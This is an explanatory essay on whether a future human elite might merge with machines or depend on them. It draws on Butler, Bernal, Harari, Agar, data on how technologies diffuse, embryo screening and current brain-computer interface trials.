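# Will a Future Human Elite Merge with Machines or Depend on Them, and Could Historical Accidents Decide?

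## What counts as merging with machines, and what counts as depending on them?

Merging with machines means joining a human mind to them so closely that its thinking runs partly or wholly on them. Depending on machines means being unable to live, work or govern without them while having little power to change the terms of their use. These are separate questions, so if machines come to do most of a society's thinking and work, the people at the top of that society could merge with them, depend on them, do both or do neither. Both ideas are much older than the computer. The English writer Samuel Butler published arguments for each idea against the other within about two years in the 1860s.

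### Butler and Wells

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines" under the pen name Cellarius. The letter, collected with its sequel in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), presents machines as a new kingdom of life that develops far faster than animals or plants. Butler argues that people are breeding their own successors by improving machines, and that people will eventually be to machines what the horse and the dog are to people.

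Butler expected machines to treat people well, as a sensible farmer treats livestock, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He thought people might even be better off tame than wild. But this would last only until machines could reproduce without help, and he noted that machines already helped make other machines. He ended by calling for every machine to be destroyed, and added that readers who replied that this was impossible would prove that their servitude had begun.

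The sequel, "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, drunken night-thoughts), appeared in the same newspaper on 29 July 1865, after Butler had gone back to England. It takes issue with "a previous correspondent", who was Butler himself. He now says that machines are extra limbs of the human body rather than creatures, and have been since some ancestor first picked up a stick. He counts an umbrella as an organ for wet weather, and writes of the well-equipped Englishman that "his memory goes in a pocket-book". Because these limbs cost money, the rich own the most, and Butler treats wealth, ahead of race, as the main division of the human species. He proposes measuring a man by the horse-power he can pay to set in motion, and names the Rothschilds, the banking family, as the most astonishing organisms the world has yet seen.

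Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, about a country that has banned machinery, gives the two arguments to rival authors. One regards machines as extra limbs and holds that only millionaires have a full set. The Erewhonians side with his opponent and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. They settle on that cut-off after years of arguing over whether to spare a kind of mangle popular with washerwomen.

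It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about self-reproducing machines, commentators disagree over whether he was supporting Darwin's theory or criticising it. The 1865 article also opens with its narrator over a glass of hot whisky. But Butler seems to have taken the second view, of machines as limbs, at least half seriously. In a later preface to the novel, he wrote that it had led him to the theory of his book *Life and Habit*, which he believed "to be quite sound".

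H. G. Wells described a case that Butler's comparison with horses and dogs leaves out, a master who has become helpless. In *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller reaches the year 802,701 and finds the Eloi, a small, gentle people who live in decaying palaces, eat fruit, play, and make no attempt to save one of their own from drowning. He thinks they descend from a leisured class. The descendants of the workers, the Morlocks, live underground among the machinery. They still make the Eloi's clothes, perhaps out of an old habit of service, but they also eat the Eloi. The traveller offers all this as a guess, and the Eloi depend on another branch of humanity rather than directly on machines, so the story works better as a picture of what comfort might do to a ruling class than as a forecast about technology. It also gives an early picture of humanity splitting in two, which the physicist J.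 D. Bernal seriously forecast in 1929.

An elite is the small group that holds most of the wealth, offices or control over the leading technology, as the Eloi's ancestors did. A historical accident is an event that could easily have gone otherwise and that changed a large, lasting outcome. The Erewhonians' decision about machinery would be one if they could just as easily have accepted the other pamphlet's argument.

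### Degrees of merging

Most of the devices Butler calls limbs do physical work, as arms and legs do. A steamship, for example, does none of its passenger's thinking. The pocket-book is the exception, and the modern argument starts with it.

People who talk about merging today use the word very loosely. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, allows that it could mean plugging electrodes into our brains or becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought it had already begun through phones, social media feeds and search engines, and said he found it very hard to resist being steered by the algorithms, which sounds more like dependence. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a newsletter essay from around the start of 2024, describes the merge as a "complex spectrum" and traces it back to writing or earlier. Writing did change what people could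 think, but the term needs a lower limit, because if writing is enough, every literate person has merged and the word distinguishes almost no one today.

The best-known candidate comes from *The Extended Mind*, by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998). They imagine Inga, who remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there, and Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened it. If he had written down 51st Street by mistake, he would have believed that instead and walked to the wrong place, even if nothing in his head were different. Three features make the notebook part of his mind: he rarely acts without consulting it where it would be relevant, he can get the information easily, and he automatically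 accepts what he reads there. They consider it arguable whether he must also have consciously endorsed each entry at some earlier time. They doubted that the internet would qualify, except for someone "unusually computer-reliant, facile with the technology, and trusting", a description that fit few people in 1998.

Clark's *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) carries the idea over to AI, with the reminder that building hybrid thinking systems is "our basic nature". Zhao (2026), in *Gradual Cognitive Externalization*, sets a stricter limit, designed to keep out things like spell-checkers. The AI must learn how this particular user decides, beyond what it knows of users in general. The user must adapt to this particular AI, so that losing it hurts performance more than swapping one equivalent tool for another would. And each adaptation must feed the other for at least six months. Zhao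 writes the requirement as

I(H_t; A_t) > τ

where H_t is the state of the person's thinking at time t, A_t is the state of the AI, and I is their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one tells an observer about the other. The link has to exceed some threshold τ. Two more conditions apply. The AI must perform the mental task about as well as the person did, on unfamiliar cases too, and it must act within the person's affairs, for instance by sending the email instead of merely predicting it.

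Otto's notebook fails Zhao's version, because a notebook does not learn about Otto. The two best-defined limits therefore give different answers on the most famous case in the subject. Zhao's also rests on a large assumption, that anything playing the same role as a piece of thinking is that piece of thinking, and that nothing more is required. The evidence that anyone has crossed the line is weak. Zhao cites studies in which programmers reorganised their work around an AI assistant and in which users' opinions drifted towards a chatbot's, but concedes that both might show bias or loss of skill, and that neither study measured all three kinds of adaptation together.

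Above the lower limit, wherever it falls, merging has four broad degrees, ordered roughly by how hard each would be to reverse.

The lightest form is constant use of AI, which varies widely. *Doom Researching* (2026) describes a researcher who first has AI fetch a reference or convert a unit, then has it summarise the literature, and later lets it decide which questions matter and what to conclude. In the last stage, the researcher uses AI mainly to feel that some work has happened. Only the middle and later stages look like merging, and the last seems to serve no useful purpose.

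The next case is working through AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves and choose their own steps. More of the thinking happens outside the person's head, but the link is looser, and a manager doesn't merge with her staff by having them do her work. Agents count as merging when they carry the person's own habits of judgement. Zhao reports that in early 2026 thousands of developers began publishing files that encode how a particular colleague, boss or parent thinks and talks, for an agent to load. Most are fixed descriptions that never adapt to anyone, and Zhao places them on the bottom two levels of the paper's scale.

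Removing a brain implant takes surgery. A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals into it. Implanted interfaces are as close a physical link as any yet made, but a person can have one without handing much thinking to the computer. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* explains that the best-known implants, from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, let people control things like laptops. Someone who moves a cursor this way may still do all her own thinking, while an office worker with no implant leaves half of his to a machine. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which has raised $252 million to work on such interfaces. Yet eWeek's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Bets on Mind-Reading Tech* repeats his remark at a press dinner that he "would definitely not sew something to my brain". He wants a more limited connection, in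 which he could think something and have ChatGPT respond, perhaps through a device that is "read-only".

The last degree is whole brain emulation, a computer copy of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain does. The copy would have no body to return to. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Doing so would require a complete map of the brain, and it raises conceptual problems that philosophers have not solved.

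### Two tests of dependence

Someone who can't manage without the machines and can't change the terms on which the machines serve is dependent on them.

Both tests appear in Butler's *Erewhon*. Its fictional anti-machine author imagines all machines and all knowledge of mechanics vanishing at once, and predicts that humanity would die out within six weeks. He also complains that machines serve people only if people serve them, and on the machines' terms. As his example shows, everybody fails the first test if "machines" means all machinery. The test becomes informative when it is applied to a particular machine in a particular role, such as whether a minister could run her department without AI, or an investor his fund.

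The sociologist Emerson defined dependence more exactly in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). One party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants the things the other controls, and falls with how easily it can get them elsewhere. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power* set out the definition in these two parts, and the first test covers both. The second test covers how much the other party needs the person, because Emerson treats power and dependence as reciprocal. A person can usually get better terms from someone who needs something in return. Butler's horse-and-dog argument is similar, in that people can expect kindness from the machines only as long as the machines need them as breeders and mechanics. For now, the companies that own the machines set the terms, so changing those terms means owning the machine, bargaining with the owner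 or having some authority over the owner.

Someone who meets only one of the tests is not dependent in the full sense. Otto cannot manage without his notebook, but he writes every word in it. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has no say over its price or behaviour, but can stop using it tomorrow.

However, someone who passes the first test may later fail it. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue in *Position* that AI should count as part of the self, but they warn of a "Sovereignty Trap", in which getting one's independent judgement back becomes prohibitively hard. They accept that people have always handed some skills over to their tools, but worry that people will hand over the job of evaluating answers without deciding to. This makes merging hard to separate from dependence. Accepting the machine's output without checking it is one of the features that made Otto's notebook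 part of his mind, and *Revising Bloom's Taxonomy for Dual-Mode Cognition in Human-AI Systems* (2026) includes a version of it among its conditions for treating a person and an AI as one thinking unit. Gutoreva and colleagues would call much the same habit "cognitive surrender". Zhao's limit goes further, since it requires that losing the AI would hurt. A person who has merged by that standard has already gone some way towards failing the first test, which makes the second more important.

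### The four combinations

A person who passes either test counts here as being in control, though this slightly overstates the control of people who can only walk away.

Butler's Rothschild is unmerged and in control, because he does his own thinking and can hire another shipping line if one displeases him. Butler would have disagreed that he is unmerged, since he counted the steamships as part of the man. Rothschild's counterpart today might be the majority owner of an AI company who reads and decides for herself and doesn't use the company's product.

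A person can be merged with a machine and still control it. Suppose an investor has worked every day for a year through OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on her own computer, stores its memory there and connects to more than fifty services. She would struggle for months without it, but she can read its memory, change its code and move it all to another machine. She has less control if the assistant relies on a company's model for hard reasoning, because the company can then raise the price or withdraw the service.

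The employee Zhao describes could be both merged with a machine and dependent on it. In Zhao's account, firms gather a worker's messages, decision logs and finished work, and use them to build an agent that answers colleagues and makes routine decisions on the worker's behalf, often so well that nobody notices. The worker rearranges the day around it. Zhao says that this arrangement meets all the conditions for merging, but soon afterwards says that present versions capture only a snapshot and belong on the two lowest levels. The second judgement seems safer. But if the firm owns the agent and it keeps learning for ten years, the worker may become unable to do the job alone, while having no say in what the agent does or whether the firm keeps it when the worker leaves. An emulated person whose computer belonged to somebody else would be in the same position, with more at stake.

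Weena, the Eloi who befriends the traveller in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, is dependent without having merged with machines. An heir may be proud that he has never spoken to a chatbot, but he still depends on machines if he lives on a fortune that AI systems invest for him, under contracts he could not renegotiate and in markets he could not follow.

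## Could a small class change itself and leave everyone else behind?

Many ruling classes have thought of themselves as a separate kind of human, but so far none has become one. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal forecast that this might change once people learned to rebuild their own bodies. Humanity might then split permanently into a changed and an unchanged kind, a division he called dimorphism. He gave the scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance of occurring". Butler had ranked people by the machinery they could afford, but Bernal thought that a class which merely lived better would never divide the species.

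### Bernal's forecast

Bernal thought human societies had so far existed mainly to feed people and keep them comfortable. He expected capitalist or Soviet industry to meet those needs eventually, though stupidity and selfish interests might delay this for centuries. Some people would then want another purpose, and might come to live in order to think. He doubted that everybody would, because evolution rarely moves a whole population into a new way of life, and more fish stayed in the sea than left it. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because humanity is now virtually one society and there was no precedent for a new type emerging from the middle of one.

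History also seemed to count against Bernal. Classes and cultures had repeatedly risen so far above the rest that the gap looked permanent, but each time the aristocracy fell or its advantages spread to everyone. Bernal thought this happened because the aristocrats differed only superficially from other people and were not advancing in a way that widened the gap. His contemporary example was the elite of Western culture, which dominated the world while every eastern country was successfully imitating it.

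He thought scientists might be different on both counts. Their work is making discoveries, so they keep advancing. He also expected psychology to make advice more powerful and force less so, until groups of experts held real sovereignty while officially remaining advisory. These experts would keep the world running as "an efficient food and comfort machine" and spend the rest of their effort on the secrets of nature. But they would still have ordinary bodies, so they would differ only superficially from everyone else.

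Bernal's remedy was surgery, which he describes in an earlier chapter that he asks readers to take as a fable. A person lives an ordinary life for sixty to a hundred and twenty years, with time for dancing, poetry and love-making, and then gives up the body. Surgeons put the brain in a rigid cylinder, keep it supplied with blood and connect its nerves to telescopes, microscopes, radio receivers and mechanical limbs. Later, brains connect to one another and form compound minds that outlive their members. People who have already had the operation soon take control of the doctors who perform it.

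Bernal expected that once some people began altering themselves, there would be "an effective bar" between them and unaltered humanity. Outsiders can't acquire a new nervous system by watching, the way they might learn a courtier's manners. The altered group would be technicians and experts, perhaps a tenth of the world's population. He thought leaving the rest alone would cause less trouble than trying to change everyone.

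In Bernal's scenario, the other nine-tenths would enjoy their bodies, arts and religions, and leave the machinery to those who wanted to run it. The rulers would use psychology and physiology to keep them docile while they felt perfectly free. Bernal guesses elsewhere in the book that most people, if they could control their own feelings, would settle for "more or less ecstatic happiness". By the time the majority noticed that something terrifying had happened, they could do nothing about it. If the altered people had moved into space by then, the Earth might become a "human zoo", run so intelligently that nobody inside knew it was one. In a much nastier version, there isn't room for both kinds, and the better organised reduce the others' numbers until they are no longer a serious inconvenience.

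In this forecast, the experts merge with machines, and the majority depends on machines that the experts control.

### What might hold the experts back

Bernal did not think the split was close, and he gave two reasons. The first was that science needs other people. Laboratories were coming to resemble factories and employed more and more routine workers, while theory needed first-class minds, which could turn up in any family. Science therefore had to recruit widely and could find the talent only through a general education for everybody, and a group that keeps taking in outsiders can't easily become a separate species. The second reason was scientists' solidarity with everyone else. They resemble their neighbours in everything except their work, and they feel that they are serving humanity even when they invent depth charges. He thought no one would be more shocked than they at the idea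 of abandoning the bulk of mankind.

Bernal expected both brakes to weaken. The first holds only until someone can inspect an infant or an ovum and know that it will become a genius, or can turn any infant into one by education. It would also fail if machines took over both the routine work and the first-class thinking. The second depends on how scientists see themselves, and he thought their curiosity might prove stronger than their humanity.

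Bertrand Russell, the philosopher, was appalled by the prospect that the existing rulers could pacify everyone without being scientists. Bernal accepted that this was possible but thought it unstable, because the rulers would become steadily less efficient while the intelligent people they had shut out became better at revolt. He also argued that if scientific rulers stopped increasing their power over the living and non-living world, they would sink into pedantry and become "a perfectly ordinary aristocracy". His argument about non-scientific rulers assumes, reasonably for 1929, that rulers must be competent or at least share power with people who are.

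Bernal's other political belief has held up poorly. He thought that scientific corporations might become almost independent states, free to run their largest experiments without consulting anyone. But he considered it unlikely that an ordinary capitalist state would let one grow so rich and powerful, so he expected the world to pass through "complete proletarian dictatorship" first. He thought that in a secure Soviet state, scientific institutions would then gradually become the government.

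No such Soviet state appeared, and capitalist states have been far more permissive than Bernal expected. Elon Musk alone controls both Neuralink and the rocket company SpaceX, which cover the two halves of Bernal's programme, mechanising the body and colonising space. In October 2026, Torres (2026) referred to Musk in passing as a "former trillionaire" in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, the sociologist James Hughes (2026) also points to Musk's political power, saying that Musk spent $44 billion on Twitter and later had free rein to attack federal agencies, including some that regulated his own businesses.

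Bernal was right that technical corporations could become very powerful, but wrong about which kind of state would allow it. He also expected scientists to be in charge, but under capitalism the owners are, and they need not be scientists. This is close to the arrangement he thought would end in revolution, though it has not yet lasted long enough for anyone to know whether it will.

### Would ordinary people have to change at all?

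In his note on the book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi calls Bernal's case for the mechanised body "balderdash". He argues that if a machine is responsive enough to serve a brain in a cylinder, an ordinary person can operate it just as well, so the surgery gains nothing. The transformed person would have the same brain and should therefore have the same mental limits. Shalizi suspects that such people would think much worse, because the brain and body evolved together and disturbing one upsets the other, as happens in a fever. He thinks most of them would probably go mad. He adds that since Bernal counts tools as part of the human species, the tools could evolve while bodies stayed as they are.

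Bernal concedes that a surgically transformed man might perform worse than a healthy one in the early stages, though he would still be better off than a dead man. Bernal insists that the unaltered body and mind must become the limiting factor "sooner or later", but he offers little to support this. He also allows that changing the body might wreck the mind or greatly improve it, and that nobody would know which in advance.

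His best answer is that the brain would not stay the same for long. He expected brains to join together and synthetic parts to replace living cells, and a person sitting at a control panel would get neither benefit. Shalizi is therefore convincing about the man in the cylinder but less so about the compound minds, which are by far the more speculative part of the book.

If the objection is right and ordinary people can work the same machines, the barrier between the two kinds of people would be access to the machines. A small class could pull ahead without surgery by keeping the machines to itself, much as Butler's millionaires did. The others could catch up, also without surgery, by buying machines, building them or voting to share them.

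### An upgraded elite

The historian Yuval Noah Harari gave a modern version of this idea in his book *Homo Deus*. In a talk about the book, published as Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017), he predicts "a new upgraded elite of superhumans", enhanced by bioengineering and brain-computer interfaces. He says kings were not really abler than their peasants, though they imagined they were. He argues that new technology could turn economic inequality into biological inequality for the first time and split humanity into castes. He thinks such a gap would be almost impossible to close.

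The remark about kings is a bit too simple, since a nobleman who could read and had eaten properly as a child had real advantages. But other people can get schooling and food too, so the example still fits Bernal's account of superficial differences.

Harari's more original contribution is to explain why Bernal's first brake could fail. He argues that states in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries paid for schools, hospitals, vaccinations and sewers because they needed millions of soldiers and workers. Even Hitler and Stalin paid for them, though not out of kindness. The best armies now rely on small numbers of professionals and on autonomous technology, and he expects much of the civilian economy to go the same way. An elite that no longer needs the masses has less reason to look after them. Open Source Ecology's *Homo Deus*, a page of extracts from Harari's book, includes a brutal statement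 of the strategy: "let go of the useless third-class carriages". In the same passage, he suggests that Brazil, to compete with Japan, might need a handful of upgraded superhumans far more than millions of healthy workers.

In Bernal's future the majority at least gets peace and plenty, while in Harari's it may get very little, particularly in poor countries. Harari thinks Sweden would tax its companies and support people who lost their jobs, and asks who would do the same for textile workers in Bangladesh.

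However, the loss of usefulness and the biological upgrade are separate claims. Harari says that elites might lose interest in the masses even without bioengineering. The Times Higher Education reviewer of *Homo Deus* doubts that the upgrade would be a new kind of inequality, because the benefits of technology have always been unequal. In the reviewer's example, HIV is in effect no longer a problem for Western medicine but is still a death sentence in Africa. This is a fair point about novelty, but a larger version of an old inequality could still be very bad for the people left behind.

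### Agar and Hughes

The philosopher Nicholas Agar asked whether anyone should create such an elite. His book *Humanity's End* (2010) opposes radical enhancement. His summary of the book, *Thoughts about our species' future* (2010), defines this as raising human abilities to levels that "greatly exceed what is currently possible for human beings". He had earlier defended milder enhancements, and the book still leaves some room for them.

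Agar's main worry is that nobody has evidence that radically enhanced people would share human values. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, supports him by noting that people are close relatives of chimpanzees, yet few take much joy in picking lice out of each other's hair. If enhanced people surpassed everyone else in ability as much as humans surpass chimps, the two groups could not deal with each other as moral equals, and the enhanced might treat the rest as a mere means. Agar gives the example of people who expect to live for many centuries. With so much life to lose, they would have good reason to test medical treatments on people with shorter life expectancies.

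Agar (2012) later adds a moral version of the danger in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, arguing that beings with a higher moral status than persons are possible and that creating them would be bad. The philosopher Allen Buchanan denies that any status above personhood exists. If Agar is right, the enhanced could be morally justified in putting their own interests first, which would be worse for everyone else than facing a merely selfish elite.

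Much of Agar's case is precautionary. He thinks advocates of radical enhancement must show that the dark scenarios are avoidable, so he does not need to show that they are likely. This gives readers a reason for caution but little help in estimating how likely they are.

Hughes, one of the four enthusiasts whom the book criticises, replied again in October 2026. He says that Agar's argument depends on a sharp break between humans and whatever comes next, and that enhancement doesn't produce one. People have taken up fire, eyeglasses, vaccines, cochlear implants and weight-loss drugs without becoming a new species. A woman with a brain prosthesis for dementia and a gene therapy against ageing still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, fund and distribute fairly. Hughes thinks Agar's fear applies much better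 to machine minds and the billionaires building them. Wealth already gives these billionaires superhuman powers of surveillance and political influence, and they already see their interests as separate from everyone else's.

The reply is persuasive about any single device, such as a pacemaker, which does not make anybody an alien. But many small changes can add up, and if one group makes every change first, the two groups may end up very different. Hughes relies on democratic governments to prevent this by sharing out the enhancements. That is in some tension with his own essay, because if billionaires have as much political power as he says, they have some influence over those governments. Bronstein reports a similar, older doubt from Agar, who found it unclear how humans and posthumans would ever agree on common rights when humans have not extended such rights to the great apes.

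So the dispute turns partly on a practical question, which is how long an advantage stays with the people who get it first.

### How quickly do advantages spread?

The best long-run figures on how technologies spread compare countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimates how long 31 technologies took to reach countries after their invention, using data on 139 countries over two centuries. The average delay was 41 years, but newer technologies arrived much sooner. Telephones took an average of 51 years and electricity 49, while personal computers and mobile phones each took 14, the internet 6, and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks 2. Among medical procedures, which are probably the closest match for bodily enhancement, heart surgery took 13 years, kidney transplants 14 and liver transplants 19, but each of these three figures comes from only 16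 to 24 countries.

The first users of a new technology in a poor country are often its richest residents, so a poor person usually waits longer than these figures suggest. Fink and colleagues also estimated how intensively countries used each technology once it had arrived. Developing economies averaged about 53 per cent of the level in advanced ones. The estimates work out at about 44 per cent for the internet and about 28 per cent for telephones.

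The same study finds that developing economies have overtaken advanced ones on 4G, at 135 per cent of their level. But the underlying data count everyone a network covers, including people who don't own a phone or can't pay for a connection, which makes the figure weaker evidence that advantages spread. The study's finding that recent technologies are closing the gap in use is based on three generations of mobile network measured this way. The next generation, 5G, looks less equal. It reached 12 per cent of Africans and 74 per cent of Europeans in 2023, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) from WIPO, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright.

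According to the report, delays also differ because some technologies need new infrastructure or a regulator's approval, which slows their spread. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022 because the internet was already in place. Genetically modified crops, by contrast, take an average of 16.5 years just to get from discovery to approval. This suggests that the lightest degree of merging, constant use of AI, can reach most of the world almost at once, at least in its cheaper forms. Anything that requires surgery will probably spread more slowly, as transplants have.

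Polygenic embryo screening, a supposed enhancement, is already on sale. It adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict how a child from each embryo would turn out, so that parents undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can choose which embryo to implant. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Orchid Health, a Californian company, calculates only health risks, while its competitor Herasight predicts more than health risks. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that another company, Nucleus Genomics, says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about height, eye colour and intelligence.

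Selecting a baby's traits costs up to $50,000, according to Small (2026) in *Parents Are Paying $50,000 to Pick Their Babies’ Eye Color and IQ*. Live Science (2026) reports that a single IVF cycle costs tens of thousands of dollars, that Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover it, and that most Americans can't afford the whole procedure. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, concludes that some families are already paying for a possible genetic advantage that others can't afford.

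The size of that advantage is much less certain than its price. Herasight told customers that most would gain one to four years of healthy life for their child. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* tried Herasight's index on a set of twenty embryos, and the healthiest gained 1.66 years. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus's model projects a 14.3-point difference in IQ among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the lowest and highest predictions, the gain over an embryo picked at random would be roughly half as much, provided the predictions were accurate. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* disputes their accuracy, arguing that no definitive set of genetic markers exists for intelligence or longevity.

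Supporters expect the price to fall. A contributor to *The practical guide to superbabies* assumes that wealthy people will get the technology first and everyone else will get it later, as innovation makes it cheaper. The contributor regards wide access as part of the industry's social contract, and also thinks that predicting IQ may cost a company almost nothing once a customer has paid for health screening. If so, a high price for the prediction is the company's choice, and competition could lower it, though that would not make IVF cheaper.

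Embryo screening is a crude form of the inspection that Bernal said would release the first brake. It is far from able to identify a genius, and it chooses only among embryos the parents have already produced, so it is not radical enhancement in Agar's sense. Bernal had little hope for changes to heredity because they would be slow and "finally limited by the possibilities of flesh and blood". Each round of selection takes a generation. If prices fell within fifteen years, other families could start using screening before the first screened children had children, though people born in the meantime could never buy it for themselves.

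### From a delay to a gap

Whether a delay matters depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose that their ability doubles every D years and that everyone else follows the same path L years behind. Taking the leaders' ability at the start as 1, after t years it is 2^(t/D), while the followers have reached 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives

ratio = 2^(L/D)

If the followers are three years behind and ability doubles every twenty years, the leaders are about 1.1 times as able, a difference few people would notice. The same delay makes them 8 times as able if ability doubles every year. The table applies the formula to some of the delays that Fink and colleagues found.

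| Delay (L) | Ability doubles every 20 years | Every 5 years | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (4G networks) | 1.07 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 3 years (the example above) | 1.1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 6 years (the internet) | 1.2 | 2.3 | 64 |
| 14 years (kidney transplants) | 1.6 | 7 | about 16,000 |

The numbers on the right are illustrations, not forecasts. They hold only if growth never slows and the ability can be measured on a scale where doubling means something, which is not true of IQ. A human body could hardly improve at that rate, so the last column would apply only to people who got most of their ability from machines.

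Still, the claim that advantages spread leaves out the speed of progress. The ratio depends on L divided by D, so faster spreading helps only if progress doesn't speed up by as much. The average delay fell from 51 years for the telephone to 2 for 4G, roughly a twenty-fifth as long. If the doubling time had shrunk by the same factor, the followers would be as far behind as before. Hughes's eyeglasses and vaccines belong on the left of the table, where a delay leaves followers only slightly behind. Bernal's old aristocracies belong even further left, since they barely improved and the ratio falls towards 1 as soon as others copy them.

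The formula also assumes that the followers keep copying the leaders. If a barrier stops them, even slow progress is enough to separate the two groups. In the harmless case, the delay is three years and the doubling time is twenty. If the followers are stopped completely, their delay grows by a year every year, and the ratio reaches about 6 after fifty years and about 35 after a hundred.

A partial barrier works differently. Fink and colleagues built on the model in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a study of 25 technologies. The study distinguishes when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively people there use it, and links low intensity to barriers such as distortions in particular industries. If followers got an enhancement three years late and drew only 53 per cent of its benefit, the ratio in the slow case would be about 2.1 instead of 1.1, but it would stay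 there as long as both groups kept improving at the same rate.

A complete and lasting barrier is therefore much more dangerous than a high price, but it is also harder to maintain. Patents expire, employees leave with what they know, and rival companies want the customers. A barrier is most likely to last when it makes the people who maintain it more powerful. Bernal's transformed doctors could maintain such a barrier because they decide who gets the next operation. A company could also do so by keeping its best machines for its own use, which would require no surgery.

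## How closely can a brain be joined to a machine today?

By October 2026, around a hundred people had received a brain implant that connects them to a computer. *Bridge Neurotech raises $13.5M to read brains with ultrasound, no implant* (Constantin, 2026) quotes this estimate from Will Biederman, whose company is trying to avoid surgery. BCI Intel's *bci implant count* gave about the same total early in the year, when Neuralink had 21 patients. Neuralink now has more than thirty, so the true number is probably a little higher. The implants are experimental and meant for people who have lost the ability to move or speak.

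### From a neuron to a word

Neurons signal to each other in brief electrical pulses, which an electrode very close to a neuron picks up as jumps in voltage. Words can't be read directly from these jumps, so a program called a decoder has to learn which patterns of activity go with which sounds or movements. To train it, researchers record the activity while the user attempts a known task, such as reading out a sentence on a screen. The decoder can then guess what the user is trying to say or do when the researchers don't know it in advance, and an ordinary computer displays the word or moves a cursor.

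Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe a man who used such an implant at home for nearly two years. He was 45 when he joined the trial in 2023 and has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons put four arrays of 64 electrodes into the part of his brain that controls the speech muscles. Wires run from the arrays to connectors fixed to his skull, and from there to a rack of computers on a cart.

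For each of the 256 electrodes, the software measures how often the voltage crosses a threshold and how strong the signal is, which produces 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent numbers into a probability for each of 39 English speech sounds and for silence. A language model then picks the most likely series of words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000, so some of the accuracy comes from patterns in English rather than from the man's brain signals.

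He has to try to speak for the device to decode his speech. At first he made sounds, and later he only moved his face, which tired him less. The electrodes pick up the commands his brain sends to his muscles, so the device decodes attempted speech and cannot transcribe his thoughts. To move the cursor, he imagines moving his right hand.

According to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, an earlier report on the same man, half an hour of attempted speech was enough training for 99.6 per cent accuracy with a fifty-word vocabulary. The next day, another 1.4 hours of training gave him 90.2 per cent accuracy with the full vocabulary.

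At home he used the implant for more than 3,800 hours and produced 183,060 sentences, at an average of 56 words a minute. With either of his previous methods, a head-controlled mouse or an interpreter who could make out his speech, he communicated fewer than seven words a minute. He also kept a full-time job. In *Living life through a brain-computer interface*, he recalls the first session as "pure elation", but says that he couldn't work independently until he could also control a mouse.

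When researchers asked him to repeat sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right if he made sounds and 96.5 per cent if he spoke silently. He managed about 31 words a minute with sound and about 50 silently. A later decoder reached 99.2 per cent. In everyday use, though, only 53.3 per cent of his sentences were completely right. He corrected another 12.9 per cent and rated 26.1 per cent as mostly correct. Part of the gap comes from strict marking, which counted "cat" for "cats" as a mistake, and from his habit of running several sentences together. But Card and colleagues accept that the system was less accurate in free conversation than in tests.

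The study covers one person, and his equipment can't leave the house. Carers need about twenty minutes a day to connect him. He selected small targets on the screen much faster with the implant's neural cursor than with an eye tracker, but the eye tracker, which requires no surgery, was faster for large targets.

### Smaller holes, or none

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the brain after surgeons remove a piece of skull. Seven patients received it in London between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. In late November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to start a pivotal trial, called LINK, in people with ALS. Regulators use the results of a pivotal trial, a late-stage study, to decide whether a device can go on sale. Silverman notes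 in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and that permission for a trial is not approval of the implant. Enrolment was open by 1 December, John-Anyaehie (2026) reported in *Neuralink ALS Trial Opens to Test Brain Implant Control*.

Its competitor Synchron makes the Stentrode, a mesh tube that a doctor threads through a vein on a catheter and leaves beside the motor cortex, where it records through the vessel wall. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reports that the procedure resembles routine stent placement, but the device has only 16 electrodes and gets a coarser signal. One user, Mark Jackson, can open apps and write text on an iPad, though at far below 56 words a minute, by producing a few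 distinct thoughts that the decoder treats as switches.

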